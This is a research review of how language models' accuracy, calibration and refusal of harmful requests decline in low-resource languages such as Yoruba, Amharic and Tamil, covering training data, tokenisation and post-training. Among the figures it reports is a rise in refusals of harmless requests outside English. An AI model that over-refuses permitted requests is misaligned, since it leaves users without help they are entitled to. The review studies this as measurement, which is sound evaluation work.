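Accuracy and safety are less closely connected in studies of models that write their own answers. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) gave two models the same mathematics problems and the same harmful and harmless requests in English and 11 other languages. Both models solved significantly fewer problems in Bengali, Hindi, Persian and Turkish, but only one refused fewer harmful requests outside English. The other refused about as many as in English, but its refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 6.4% to between 13.0% and 23.7%.

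Both results could still have a single cause if the models respond differently to uncertainty. A model that is unsure what a Bengali request means could refuse as a precaution or try to help, and which it does may depend on its post-training. Even so, a developer couldn't tell from the loss of accuracy alone which problem to look for.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compares accuracy and safety across ten leading commercial and open models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, higher accuracy on Global-MMLU went with a lower rate of harmful answers to adversarial prompts, with a correlation of −0.47. The researchers then subtracted each model's average and each language's average, to see, for example, whether a model that is more accurate in Spanish than its general ability and the usual Spanish score would predict is also safer in Spanish than expected. After this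 adjustment, the correlation weakened to −0.03.

This counts against a cause that acts on particular combinations of model and language, such as one company's training data having an unusual amount of Spanish. It doesn't rule out a cause that affects all models in a language equally, because subtracting the language averages would hide it. The test may also be too noisy to detect a weak link. Each accuracy score came from 500 questions, so chance could move it by about 3 points, and several languages differ by less than that. The safety prompts were also specific to each country, so the effects of language and country are mixed.

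Poor comprehension can make a model look safer. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models with 3 to 14 billion weights could identify the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in four lower-resource languages. Their rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in those languages. With copyright requests excluded, the fall came from requests the models hadn't understood, where the rate dropped from 63.8% to 53.7%. On requests they had understood, it rose from 67.9% in English to 71.0%.

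When a model misunderstands prompts, its accuracy, refusal rate and rate of harmful answers can all fall. In Dahir's Somali test, Aya refused fewer harmful requests than it did in English, but it also complied with fewer.

Language alone doesn't determine how safe a model is, either. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that two models differed by up to 31 points on the same safety measure in Swahili. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that a model's accuracy in a language on Global-MMLU, a knowledge test, didn't predict how well it judged safety in that language, though the comparison covered only four languages.

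Training can also change accuracy and refusals separately. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), refusal training reduced the accuracy of 8-billion-parameter Llama models, and did so more in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

### The nearest studies to a three-way test

Two benchmarks measure both accuracy and safety, but neither measures calibration. The older one, *XTRUST* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), tested five models in ten mostly high-resource languages on hallucination, illegal activities and other topics. GPT-4 did worst in Korean at telling factual statements from false ones (38.0%), yet it recognised illegal acts in Korean 91.5% of the time. However, its ranking of languages on the true-or-false test means little, because it averaged only 47.9%, about what guessing would give.

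*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on healthcare questions in 15 languages, including four low-resource languages (Hausa, Nepali, Somali and Swahili). It measured accuracy, refusals of adversarial requests and how often a model said it was unsure when told to do so instead of guessing. Every model expressed uncertainty least often, on average, in the low-resource languages. But only eight models refused less often in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones, and the other five refused more often.

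The largest rise was in a small Qwen model, from 45.2% to 70.4%. The model spotted nonsensical medical questions with 67.2% accuracy in English and between 53% and 56% in the four low-resource languages. In those languages it was less accurate and expressed uncertainty less often, but it seemed safer. Some of the apparent refusals may have been replies that made little sense, because the judge had only two labels, one for safe answers and refusals and the other for unsafe answers.

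How often a model admits uncertainty doesn't measure its calibration, because a model that always said it was unsure would score 100% however often it would have been right. The results also depend on which high-resource language is the baseline. Gemini 1.5 Flash admitted uncertainty 70% of the time in English, between 85% and 98% in the low-resource languages, and 97% or more in most of the other high-resource ones. It looks more cautious in Hausa than in English, but less cautious than in Spanish.

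Refusals of different kinds of harmful request seem to have a common source. Zhang and colleagues looked for separate factors behind them and found one dominant factor, more than seven times as strong as the next. A model that reliably refuses one kind of request therefore tends to refuse the others. Nobody seems to have run the same analysis with accuracy and calibration included, which would test directly whether the three declines share a common factor.

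For Llama, we can at least put results from two studies side by side. The accuracy and confidence figures below come from the exam questions that Zhou and colleagues gave to Llama 3, and the refusal rates come from Aziz and colleagues' test of Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy and refusal rates are percentages, and the two confidence columns are in percentage points.

| Language | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Confidence when right minus when wrong | Harmful requests refused |
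|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2 | −2.4 | 23.8 | 92.7 |
| Japanese | 43.0 | −19.0 | 5.0 | 57.0 |
| Swahili | 32.2 | −0.7 | 3.9 | 38.6 |
| Yoruba | 27.4 | +2.0 | 2.8 | 20.8 |

Accuracy, refusals and the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers all fall in the same order across languages. The match between average confidence and accuracy doesn't follow this order, since it is worst in Japanese.

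Four languages are too few to establish a pattern, since the three non-English ones would rank in the same order on any two measures one time in six by chance. The order also does not hold for another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which refused nearly twice as many harmful requests in Yoruba as in Swahili. The shrinking difference in confidence between correct and wrong answers is partly unavoidable, because a model that is mostly guessing in Yoruba has little basis for being more confident in its correct guesses than in its wrong ones.

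## Can thin training data explain all three declines?

Thin training data probably explains much of the loss of accuracy in low-resource languages. It explains miscalibration less well, and no experiment seems to have tested whether it makes models refuse fewer harmful requests. Accuracy depends on more than the amount of text in the language itself. Malay has little web text, yet models lose about as little accuracy in it as in German, probably because much of what they learn from Indonesian also applies to Malay.

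### From few examples to three declines

A model trained on little Amharic misreads more questions, so its accuracy falls. Pre-training penalises confident wrong predictions more than hesitant ones, so a model that sees little Amharic text has its misplaced confidence corrected less. If a harmful request contains words the model has rarely seen, the refusals it learned in English may not carry over.

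Facts and ideas about harm can be even scarcer. If the training text describes a dangerous drug interaction only in English, the model has to connect an Amharic question with what it learned from English. If that connection is weak, the model could answer a medical question wrongly and comply with a request for poison.

The link between the amount of text and prediction error is well established. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion weights, using text in more than 400 languages. They measured loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts text it has not been trained on, and fitted the equation

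$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}.$$

Here *N* is the number of weights, $D_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective amount of training text, and *E* is the error that remains however large both become. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. Less text makes the last term larger, and a bigger model can't remove it.

Developers can repeat a small collection of text, but each repetition adds less. If a language has *U* different tokens and the model trains on *D* tokens of it in total, repeats included, the effective amount once *D* exceeds *U* is

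$$U\left[1+\frac{1-e^{-\lambda(D/U-1)}}{\lambda}\right].$$

The constant λ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If λ were 0.5, training on the same Swahili text four times would help about as much as training once on 2.6 times as much fresh text, and no amount of repetition could help more than training once on three times as much. In the web collection that Longpre and colleagues used, Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili each have less than 0.3% as many tokens as English. Repeating the Hindi and Swahili text many times brought diminishing returns.

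The effective amount of training data for a language also includes text in other languages, each with its own weight. A model can therefore do well in a language with little text of its own if text in another language is a good substitute.

### Words split into many tokens

Tokenisers also tend to split words in low-resource languages into more tokens. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measures this with the tokenisation premium, the average number of tokens in a sentence divided by the number in its English counterpart. Shan, a language of Myanmar, had a premium of 19 with the tokeniser of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Small languages in Latin script often had low premiums, so a shortage of text doesn't always lead to heavy splitting.

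Splitting words could lower accuracy because the model has to work out their meaning from fragments that mean little by themselves. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect on AfriMMLU, a set of exam questions in 16 African languages. For each of ten models and five subjects, they compared accuracy with the average number of tokens per word. Accuracy was lower where words broke into more tokens in all 50 comparisons, but only 12 remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. In those 12, each extra token per word was associated with accuracy 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower.

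As Lundin and colleagues acknowledge, languages with more tokens per word also tend to have less training text, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Their statistics also imply 17 data points in each comparison, one more than the number of African languages in the study. If the extra point was English, which has high accuracy and few tokens per word, it could account for part of the association.

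*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) found no clear association among 15 African languages. The table gives some of the results, with tokens per word as a multiple of the English figure and GPT-4o's average accuracy on three tests.

| Language | Tokens per word, relative to English | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.35 | 69.1 |
| Wolof | 1.52 | 37.0 |
| Swahili | 1.54 | 74.4 |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 63.6 |
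| Zulu | 2.26 | 63.2 |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 59.3 |

Wolof and Swahili words break into about the same number of tokens, but GPT-4o's accuracy is twice as high in Swahili. Amharic has by far the most tokens per word, yet accuracy is 22 points higher in Amharic than in Wolof. Across the 15 languages, the correlation between tokens per word and accuracy was 0.04. Somide attributes the differences in accuracy mainly to the amount of training text, but did not measure it. With so few languages, only a correlation stronger than about 0.5 could be distinguished from chance, so tokenisation may still have a moderate effect.

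The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Both studies used the same version of GPT-4o, and in Lundin and colleagues' work, none of the five associations for that model remained significant after the correction. The link was stronger in some smaller models, such as Microsoft's Phi-4.

Tokenisation also depends on the developer's choices. Amharic needs 7.36 times as many tokens per word as English with GPT-5's tokeniser, but only 2.47 times as many with Gemma 4's. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found a premium for Bengali of 1.56 with GPT-4o's tokeniser and about 4.5 with those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Yoruba uses Latin script but had the highest premium of any language with GPT-4o's tokeniser, perhaps because it has many accented letters.

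*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) provides the best evidence on cause. It trained 123 models with 54 tokenisers and found that tokeniser choice mattered most for low-resource languages. But two ways of giving these languages a larger share of the vocabulary made the models' predictions in them worse, especially when training repeated the same text. A larger vocabulary may leave too few examples of each token. If so, a better tokeniser can't fully make up for a shortage of text.

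### The curse of multilinguality

Languages may also compete for a model's limited capacity. In 2020, Conneau and colleagues called this the "curse of multilinguality". When they added languages to a model of fixed size, low-resource languages at first benefited from text in the other languages, but beyond some point performance fell. Many early tests used small models. In 2024, Chang and colleagues tested 250 languages, but their models had at most 45 million weights.

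Longpre and colleagues found a milder effect in larger models. For a model trained on *K* languages with an equal amount of text in each, they estimated the loss in one language as

$$L=L_\infty+A\frac{K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}}+B\frac{K^{-0.04}}{D_t^{\beta}},$$

where $D_t$ is the amount of text in that language. Multiplying the number of languages by four raises the middle term by about 16%, because the languages share the same weights. It lowers the last term by about 5%, because text in the added languages partly replaces text in the original one. To keep the loss the same, a developer would need a model about 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language.

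The extra cost is modest for a large company, but the equation assumes that equal amounts of text are available in every language and doesn't account for repeated text. Amharic has less text available than French, so the result may be too optimistic for the smallest languages. Adding languages also harmed larger models less, which is consistent with the greater losses of small models in low-resource languages.

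Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found almost no curse of multilinguality in models with 3 billion weights. They increased the number of languages from 25 to 400 while keeping English at 40 billion tokens. When the other languages appeared in proportion to their available text, English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages, and loss in the other languages stayed stable. When they gave small languages a larger share, average loss outside English rose by up to about 0.1, which they attribute partly to noisy text in those languages.

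Adding English text doesn't seem to harm performance in other languages either, unless it replaces text in those languages. With non-English text fixed at 90 billion tokens, adding English until it made up 60% of the total did no harm to the other languages. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, the model's loss on those languages began to rise once English exceeded about 40%, because more English then meant less text in the others. Performance in a language therefore depends more on the amount of training text in that language than on the share of English. These results are averages over many languages, though, and could hide harm to the smallest ones.

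Competition between languages can still be severe on a narrow task. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studied models that rewrite informal spelling in standard form. On average, performance peaked with two or three languages and was about 40% lower with twelve. The drop was about 52% when the researchers capped the total amount of training text. They couldn't tell whether the languages interfered with one another or each received too few weights or too little training.

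*ÜberWeb* (DatologyAI, 2026) attributes many reported losses to poor text instead. It reports that carefully selected text kept multilingual performance high even when that text made up less than 8% of the total. DatologyAI specialises in curating training data, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the finding agrees with the results from Foroutan and colleagues. For a general-purpose model, competition between languages is probably a smaller problem than the amount and quality of text in each.

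### Web share and calibration

Calibration is somewhat better in languages with more web text. Zhou and colleagues compared Llama 3's results on the Belebele reading test with each language's share of Common Crawl. Languages with a larger share tended to have a higher AUROC (rank correlation 0.66) and a lower Brier score (rank correlation −0.59). The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better.

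The AUROC result is easier to interpret. If a model gives every answer the same confidence *p* and is right a share *p* of the time, its Brier score is

$$p(1-p).$$

A model that guesses among four options with 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 18.8%, while one that answers half the questions correctly with 50% confidence gets 25%, which looks worse because lower scores are better. This happened with Llama 3, which answered 66.8% of the questions correctly in Azerbaijani and 31.2% in Yoruba but had a better Brier score in Yoruba (20.4% against 21.4%).

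A correlation of 0.66 also leaves more than half of the variation in the AUROC rankings unexplained. Web share is only a proxy for Llama 3's training mix. Languages with more web text also tend to have cleaner text, better tokenisation and more attention during post-training, and any of these could produce the correlation. Accuracy could too, since it tends to rise and fall with AUROC.

Zhou and colleagues also compared two generations of Qwen. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on text in 29 languages and Qwen3 on text in 119. On the exam questions in 15 languages, the gap in expected calibration error between English and the other languages was 5.45 points for Qwen2.5 and 1.56 for Qwen3. The wider language coverage may explain the smaller gap.

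But Alibaba also doubled the amount of training text, from 18 trillion to 36 trillion tokens, and the Qwen3 model was slightly larger, with 8 billion weights instead of 7 billion. Post-training may have changed too. The gap in AUROC was 8.05 points in Qwen2.5 and 8.85 in Qwen3, so Qwen3's confidence was no closer to being equally informative in every language.

Yoruba accounts for much of Qwen2.5's larger calibration gap. The model got only 2% of the Yoruba questions right, probably because it often failed to give a valid option. Without Yoruba, its gap falls from 5.45 points to about 3.5. The 3.9-point narrowing could also be chance, since a rough calculation from the published uncertainty ranges gives a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way. Calibration outside English clearly improved, with the average error falling from 21.2% to 13.7%, but this comparison can't show how much of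 that improvement came from adding languages.

### Fine-tuning in Tamil and Swahili

Du and colleagues changed the training data, which gives better evidence of cause. They ran 81 fine-tuning experiments on the three models from which most of their 25 decision models were built. Most runs used 24,000 training items. The table compares some of these runs with the untuned models and with other developers' published decision models. The accuracy columns give the change from English, and the last column gives the average growth in overconfidence across 13 languages, all in percentage points.

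| Starting model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, Tamil | Accuracy, Swahili | Overconfidence growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | None | −3.9 | −5.9 | +3.0 |
| Gemma 4 | English and 13 other languages | −4.0 | −5.8 | +1.1 |
| Gemma 4 | Published models | −4.0 | −5.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.8 | None | −21.4 | −14.6 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3.8 | English only | −19.6 | −11.9 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 | English and 13 other languages | −14.4 | −10.7 | +1.0 |
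| Qwen3.8 | Published models | −15.4 | −9.3 | +1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | None | −16.3 | −10.6 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | English and 13 other languages | −12.5 | −9.2 | +1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | Published models | −4.6 | −9.1 | +1.6 |

Before decision tuning, Qwen3.8 lost more than five times as much accuracy in Tamil as Gemma 4. Tamil's share of the web is the same for both models, so it can't explain the difference, but the amount of Tamil each company used in training might. Du and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from pre-training. Their experiments rule out decision tuning as the source, but not any earlier post-training by Google or Alibaba.

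Across the published models, language explained 60% of the variation in accuracy loss and the starting model explained 34%. Only 4 of those 34 points came from some starting models being generally weaker outside English. The other 30 came from particular models doing unusually well or badly in particular languages, as Qwen3.8 does in Tamil. This pattern would appear if companies trained on very different amounts of Tamil but similar amounts of German, but differences in tokenisers or post-training could also produce it.

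Adding text in the weak language helped Qwen3.8, but with sharply diminishing returns. Its loss in Tamil shrank from 19.6 points to 13.9 when 2,000 of the 24,000 items were in Tamil, and only to 11.9 when 8,000 were. In Swahili, the loss went from 11.9 points to 9.2 and then 8.7. Gemma 4, which had less to gain, showed no change beyond chance in either language. Training all of the model's weights didn't work better than training the small set of added weights used in most runs.

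A remaining loss of 12 points fits the idea that Qwen3.8's pre-training included too little Tamil, since a few thousand short items can't replace billions of tokens. The quick early gain is harder to explain this way, because 2,000 items are far too few to teach a model Tamil. The subject of the items also hardly mattered. The loss was 13.9 points after tuning on 4,000 Tamil items about recognising users' intentions and topics, and 13.2 after tuning on 4,000 about logical relations and causes. Tuning probably made it easier for the model to use Tamil it had already learned.

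Some skills improved in Tamil without any Tamil training items. After training on English mathematics problems, Qwen3.8's accuracy on Tamil ones rose from 55.7% to 84.3%. But training on English examples of judging whether a passage was relevant to a question lowered accuracy on that task in Tamil from 93.7% to 67.0%. English accuracy stayed within 3 points, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the drop.

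The published Qwen3.5 models are the clearest sign that a weakness in the starting model need not be permanent. The untuned model lost 16.3 points in Tamil, but the two published models built on it lost an average of only 4.6. Du and colleagues couldn't match this with their own version, which lost 9.6 points even with twelve times as many training items. The Qwen developers may have used far more Tamil text or a better method, but they haven't disclosed their training mixtures.

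Untuned Gemma 4 was on average 2.8 points less accurate outside English but 0.2 points more confident, so its overconfidence was 3.0 points higher than in English. Fine-tuning barely changed the accuracy loss, but it reduced the rise in overconfidence to between 1.1 and 2.1 points and cut calibration error outside English from 17.1% to about 10%. Missing knowledge of these languages therefore can't have caused all of the original miscalibration.

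Untuned Qwen3.8 lost an average of 6.0 points of accuracy outside English, about twice as much as Gemma 4, but its overconfidence grew slightly less than Gemma 4's. Thin data may start the problem by lowering accuracy, but how much confidence falls along with accuracy seems to depend on the model's later training.

### Why Malay loses so little

Malay is low-resource by its share of web text, but the 25 decision models lost only 1.6 points of accuracy in it, less than in any other language. If only the amount of text in a language mattered, the loss in Malay should have been much closer to the losses in Tamil and Swahili than to the loss in German.

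Part of Malay's advantage comes from machine translation, which made the questions easier. On human-translated questions, the loss was 2.3 points in Malay, compared with 1.7 in Spanish and 2.1 in German, French and Russian. Malay is no longer first there, but it still does about as well as languages with far more web text.

Malay's similarity to Indonesian is the most likely reason. The two languages share an alphabet and much of their vocabulary and grammar, and Indonesian has enough web text to count as high-resource. Longpre and colleagues found notable positive transfer between them, meaning that training on one improves predictions in the other. If a model had 1 billion tokens of Malay and 40 billion of Indonesian, and each Indonesian token were worth a tenth of a Malay one, the effective amount of Malay would be 5 billion tokens, five times the Malay text alone. Language-detection software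 may also label some Malay pages as Indonesian, which would make Malay text look scarcer than it is.

Swahili uses the Latin alphabet too, and its words split into fewer tokens than those of many African languages. But its close Bantu relatives also have little text. Tamil's relatives, including Telugu and Malayalam, have more text than most Bantu languages but use different scripts. So a familiar alphabet is not enough, and a related language probably helps most when it has plenty of text in the same script.

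The pre-training experiments broadly support this. Longpre and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of text in two languages and compared them with models trained on one. They scored each pair so that zero meant the second language had no effect on learning the first. The average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Both averages are negative, so the second language hindered learning on average, and most of the benefit of a shared script came from reducing that interference. They measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest, so scores for particular pairs are less certain than the overall difference.

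A related language may help most when a language has very little text. Foroutan and colleagues trained models on Slavic languages and other languages in Cyrillic script, together with large amounts of English or Russian. English and Russian helped about equally when either made up no more than half of the text. At 60% or more, which left less text for the other languages, Russian helped slightly more. A mixture of English and Russian worked best. In the comparison by Longpre and colleagues, English was also among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 languages, so a large supply of varied text can help even when the languages aren't closely related.

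These studies show that counting only a language's own text can be misleading. The thin-data explanation fits Malay much better when it counts all the useful text a model receives, including text in related languages, than when it relies on Malay's share of the web. None of the studies shows that script or related languages matter more than volume in general.

### Does it reach refusals?

The evidence that thin data weakens refusals is indirect. The pre-training studies measured prediction error and performance on ordinary tasks, and Foroutan and colleagues didn't examine post-training, where models learn most of their refusals. The safety tasks in the study by Du and colleagues require a model only to label harmful text, not to refuse requests. Training on English toxicity data didn't improve labelling accuracy in either English or Tamil, so the study doesn't show whether a gain in English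 would carry over to Tamil.

Poor comprehension could still weaken refusals. It may explain why, in the test by Aziz and colleagues, Qwen2.5 refused harmful requests in Amharic about as rarely as harmless ones. But Gemma 2 refused most of the harmful Amharic requests. As with Tamil accuracy, the language's share of the web can't explain the difference between the models, but the amount of Amharic text each company used might, as might the number of Amharic examples in post-training.

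A direct test would compare the accuracy, calibration and refusals of two models that had the same post-training and differed only in how much Amharic was in their pre-training data. If thin data causes all three declines, the model trained on more Amharic should do better on all three measures.

Even if thin training data explained all three declines, it would not explain some unsafe answers. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, several commercial models were least safe in English, the language with by far the most training text.

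## Can English-centred post-training explain all three declines?

English-centred post-training probably accounts for part of the decline in refusals. It explains little of the loss of accuracy, because base models already show most of that loss. It can make a model badly overconfident in a language such as Yoruba, but in the most detailed experiment it harmed calibration even more in English.

### Two kinds of shallow training

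Post-training may mainly change the first few words of a reply, as Qi and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They found that, on harmful requests, assistants differed most from their base models in the probabilities of the first few tokens. Even a base model tends to continue a refusal once given its opening words, so much of safety training may consist of making those words likely.

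An assistant trained to begin refusals with an apology in English may give little extra probability to the equivalent words in Khmer. If its reply then starts like an ordinary answer, it may continue as one. Training that mostly affects the first token could also distort confidence without changing the model's knowledge, because on multiple-choice questions that token is often the answer itself, and researchers often measure the model's confidence by the token's probability.

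Post-training may also be shallow because it covers few languages. A model trained on thousands of refusals in English and none in Khmer has to generalise from the English examples to refuse in Khmer. Instruction tuning also trains the model on one reply per request and pushes the probability of that reply towards 100%. This may make the model more confident in both English and Yoruba but somewhat more accurate only in English.

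These problems need different remedies. Adding Khmer refusals to the training data would widen its coverage, but each refusal might still depend on its opening words. Neither these refusals nor better English ones would teach a model much Khmer.

If narrow post-training caused a decline, the gap between English and Khmer should be small in the base model and grow during post-training. It should then shrink when developers add Khmer examples.

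### Instruction tuning and Yoruba

Huang and colleagues tested how post-training affects accuracy and calibration. They instruction-tuned three base models on each of three datasets (Alpaca, OpenHermes and Tulu 3) in high-resource languages, without reinforcement learning. They then tested the models on Global-MMLU in 42 languages and MMLU-ProX in 29. For each question, they measured the probability the model assigned to each option and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 100%.

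Most of the accuracy gap existed before tuning. On Global-MMLU, the Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 60.3% in English and 30.8% in Yoruba, a gap of 29.5 points. After tuning on OpenHermes, the gap was 31.7 points. Mistral 7B's gap shrank slightly, from 31.1 points to 30.1, and Gemma 2 2B's grew from 18.5 to 23.3.

This is the main objection to blaming post-training, and it is hard to answer in the case of accuracy. The untuned models in the study by Du and colleagues may already have had some post-training, but Huang and colleagues started from base models, so that doubt does not apply to these three.

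Calibration changed much more than accuracy. Gemma's average ECE over the 42 languages rose from 5.1% to 31.7% after tuning on OpenHermes, while its average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 37.2%. The table gives the ECE in English and Yoruba, in per cent. "Smoothed" refers to label smoothing, a change to the training targets.

| Model and tuning data | English, base | English, tuned | English, smoothed | Yoruba, base | Yoruba, tuned | Yoruba, smoothed |
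|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, OpenHermes | 3.2 | 31.1 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 24.0 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Alpaca | 3.2 | 24.9 | 13.9 | 6.8 | 14.1 | 14.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Tulu 3 | 3.2 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 11.0 | 5.3 |
| Mistral 7B, OpenHermes | 2.2 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca | 2.2 | 23.4 | 15.8 | 6.9 | 17.6 | 7.5 |
| Mistral 7B, Tulu 3 | 2.2 | 11.0 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
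| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenHermes | 2.0 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 2.0 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 4.9 |

Tuning Gemma on OpenHermes made it more confident in Yoruba but barely more accurate. Its accuracy rose from 27.6% to 29.6%, still close to guessing, while its ECE more than tripled. Huang and colleagues emphasise this pattern because the tuning data contained no Yoruba.

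But the same tuning damaged calibration more in English. All three base models had a higher ECE in Yoruba than in English, while all nine tuned models had a lower ECE in Yoruba. Instruction tuning on high-resource data made most of these models overconfident in both languages and, if anything, hid the difference between the two, so it can't be the reason why calibration is worse in Yoruba than in English.

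After tuning on OpenHermes, Gemma's ECE was highest in Hindi, at 41.7%, and lowest in Amharic, at 18.7%. Tuning may raise confidence more in languages the model can partly read than in those where all four options look about equally likely. The lower ECE in Amharic doesn't make the model reliable there, since its accuracy is only 28.1%. Huang and colleagues don't report AUROC, so we can't tell from their results whether tuning made confidence better or worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

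The effect also depends on the test. On MMLU-ProX, Mistral's average ECE fell from 15.0% to 13.2% after tuning on OpenHermes and to 12.9% after tuning on Tulu 3, but rose to 19.7% after tuning on Alpaca. The choice of tuning data can evidently matter as much as whether the model is tuned at all.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing tells the model to be slightly less certain of every training example. Ordinary training aims for a probability of 100% on the token that actually came next. With label smoothing, the target for token *k* is

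$$q_k=(1-\beta)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y]+\frac{\beta}{K},$$

where *y* is the correct token, *K* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and β is the smoothing rate. The term $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. At the rate of 0.1 used in the table, the target for the correct token is just over 90%, and the other tokens share the rest equally. The model no longer gains anything by moving from 95% to 99%.

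Smoothing almost completely reversed the damage OpenHermes did to Gemma's calibration. The model's average ECE dropped from 31.7% to 4.4%, and its accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Smoothing also helped in Yoruba, even though the smoothed examples contained no Yoruba text, so a remedy applied in one language can carry over to another. The benefit was less reliable in Yoruba, where smoothing lowered the ECE of seven of the nine tuned models and slightly raised that of the other two, than in English, where it lowered the ECE of all nine.

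Du and colleagues found that label smoothing increased overconfidence growth in their own training runs. This can be consistent with the lower ECEs, because overconfidence growth compares each language with English. Suppose smoothing lowers a model's confidence from 90% to 82% in English and from 70% to 68% in Tamil. If accuracy stays the same, overconfidence growth rises by 6 points, even though the model is less confident in both languages. A developer who wants to use one confidence threshold for every language should therefore check both measures.

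Adjusting confidence after training has a similar limitation. Du and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of their decision models to fit English questions, then applied the same adjustment to the other languages. The adjustment was too large for those languages and left the models 2.1 points underconfident on average.

### Safety training in ten languages

The gap in refusals appears during post-training, at least in one older model. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) studied the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 and trained mostly on English. They machine-translated a set of safety examples and trained the model on them in five high-resource languages, including English, and five low-resource languages (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Khalkha Mongolian and Urdu).

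GPT-4 sorted the replies to harmful requests into harmful answers, refusals and irrelevant text. The harmful rate in the table is the share of relevant replies that were harmful. All figures are percentages.

| Version of Llama 2 | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Relevant replies, high-resource | Relevant replies, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
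| Tuned on safety examples | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| Tuned, then reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

The harmful rate differed by 3 points between the two groups in the base model, by 13 after tuning and by 21 in Meta's chat version. A base model hardly refuses anything in any language, so its gap would be small even if it recognised harm less well in Hausa than in English. The wider gap after tuning is therefore not enough to show that post-training created the difference in recognising harm.

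Meta's safety training partly carried over to low-resource languages. It lowered the rate of harmful responses by 23 points in those languages, compared with 42 in high-resource ones. Meta hasn't said which languages its safety examples were in.

Coverage alone doesn't explain the remaining gap. Shen and colleagues used the same translated examples in all ten languages, and the gap still grew. When they tuned the model on one low-resource language at a time, the harmful rate barely improved in any language. They concluded that pre-training is the bottleneck, because a model trained on very little Igbo may not learn much from Igbo safety examples.

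Shen and colleagues' direct test of that conclusion is weak. They repeated the safety tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with additional multilingual pre-training. The harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than for ordinary Llama 2 in both the low-resource and the high-resource languages, so the gap between them did not change. Poor translations could also explain why the model learned so little from the low-resource examples, since they used a fairly small translation model and had no money for a high-quality human check.

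The harmful rate also excludes irrelevant replies, which made up most of the output in the low-resource languages. Multiplying the averages in the table gives rough shares of all replies. By this estimate, Meta's chat version refused about 58% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages and 16% in the low-resource ones, and gave harmful answers to about 32% and 21% respectively. Harmful answers were less common in the low-resource languages, despite the large drop in refusals, because so many replies there were irrelevant.

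### Do reward models guess in low-resource languages?

*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe et al., 2026), a review of 207 studies, makes the stronger claim that safety training after pre-training is "structurally ineffective" in low-resource languages. It reports that reward models, which score the assistant's answers during reinforcement learning, are only 49–50% accurate in these languages. Accuracy here is the share of answer pairs in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score, so guessing gives 50%. At that level, training would push the assistant towards worse answers as often as better ones.

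The figure comes from Shen and colleagues, who trained a single reward model on machine-translated rankings. Its accuracy was 63.3% in the five high-resource languages and 49.4% in the five low-resource ones. A change to the training method raised these to 65.9% and 49.9%. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the claim rests mainly on this work and needs replication. Elsewhere they write that the claim holds regardless of a model's scale, but results from one reward model can't establish that.

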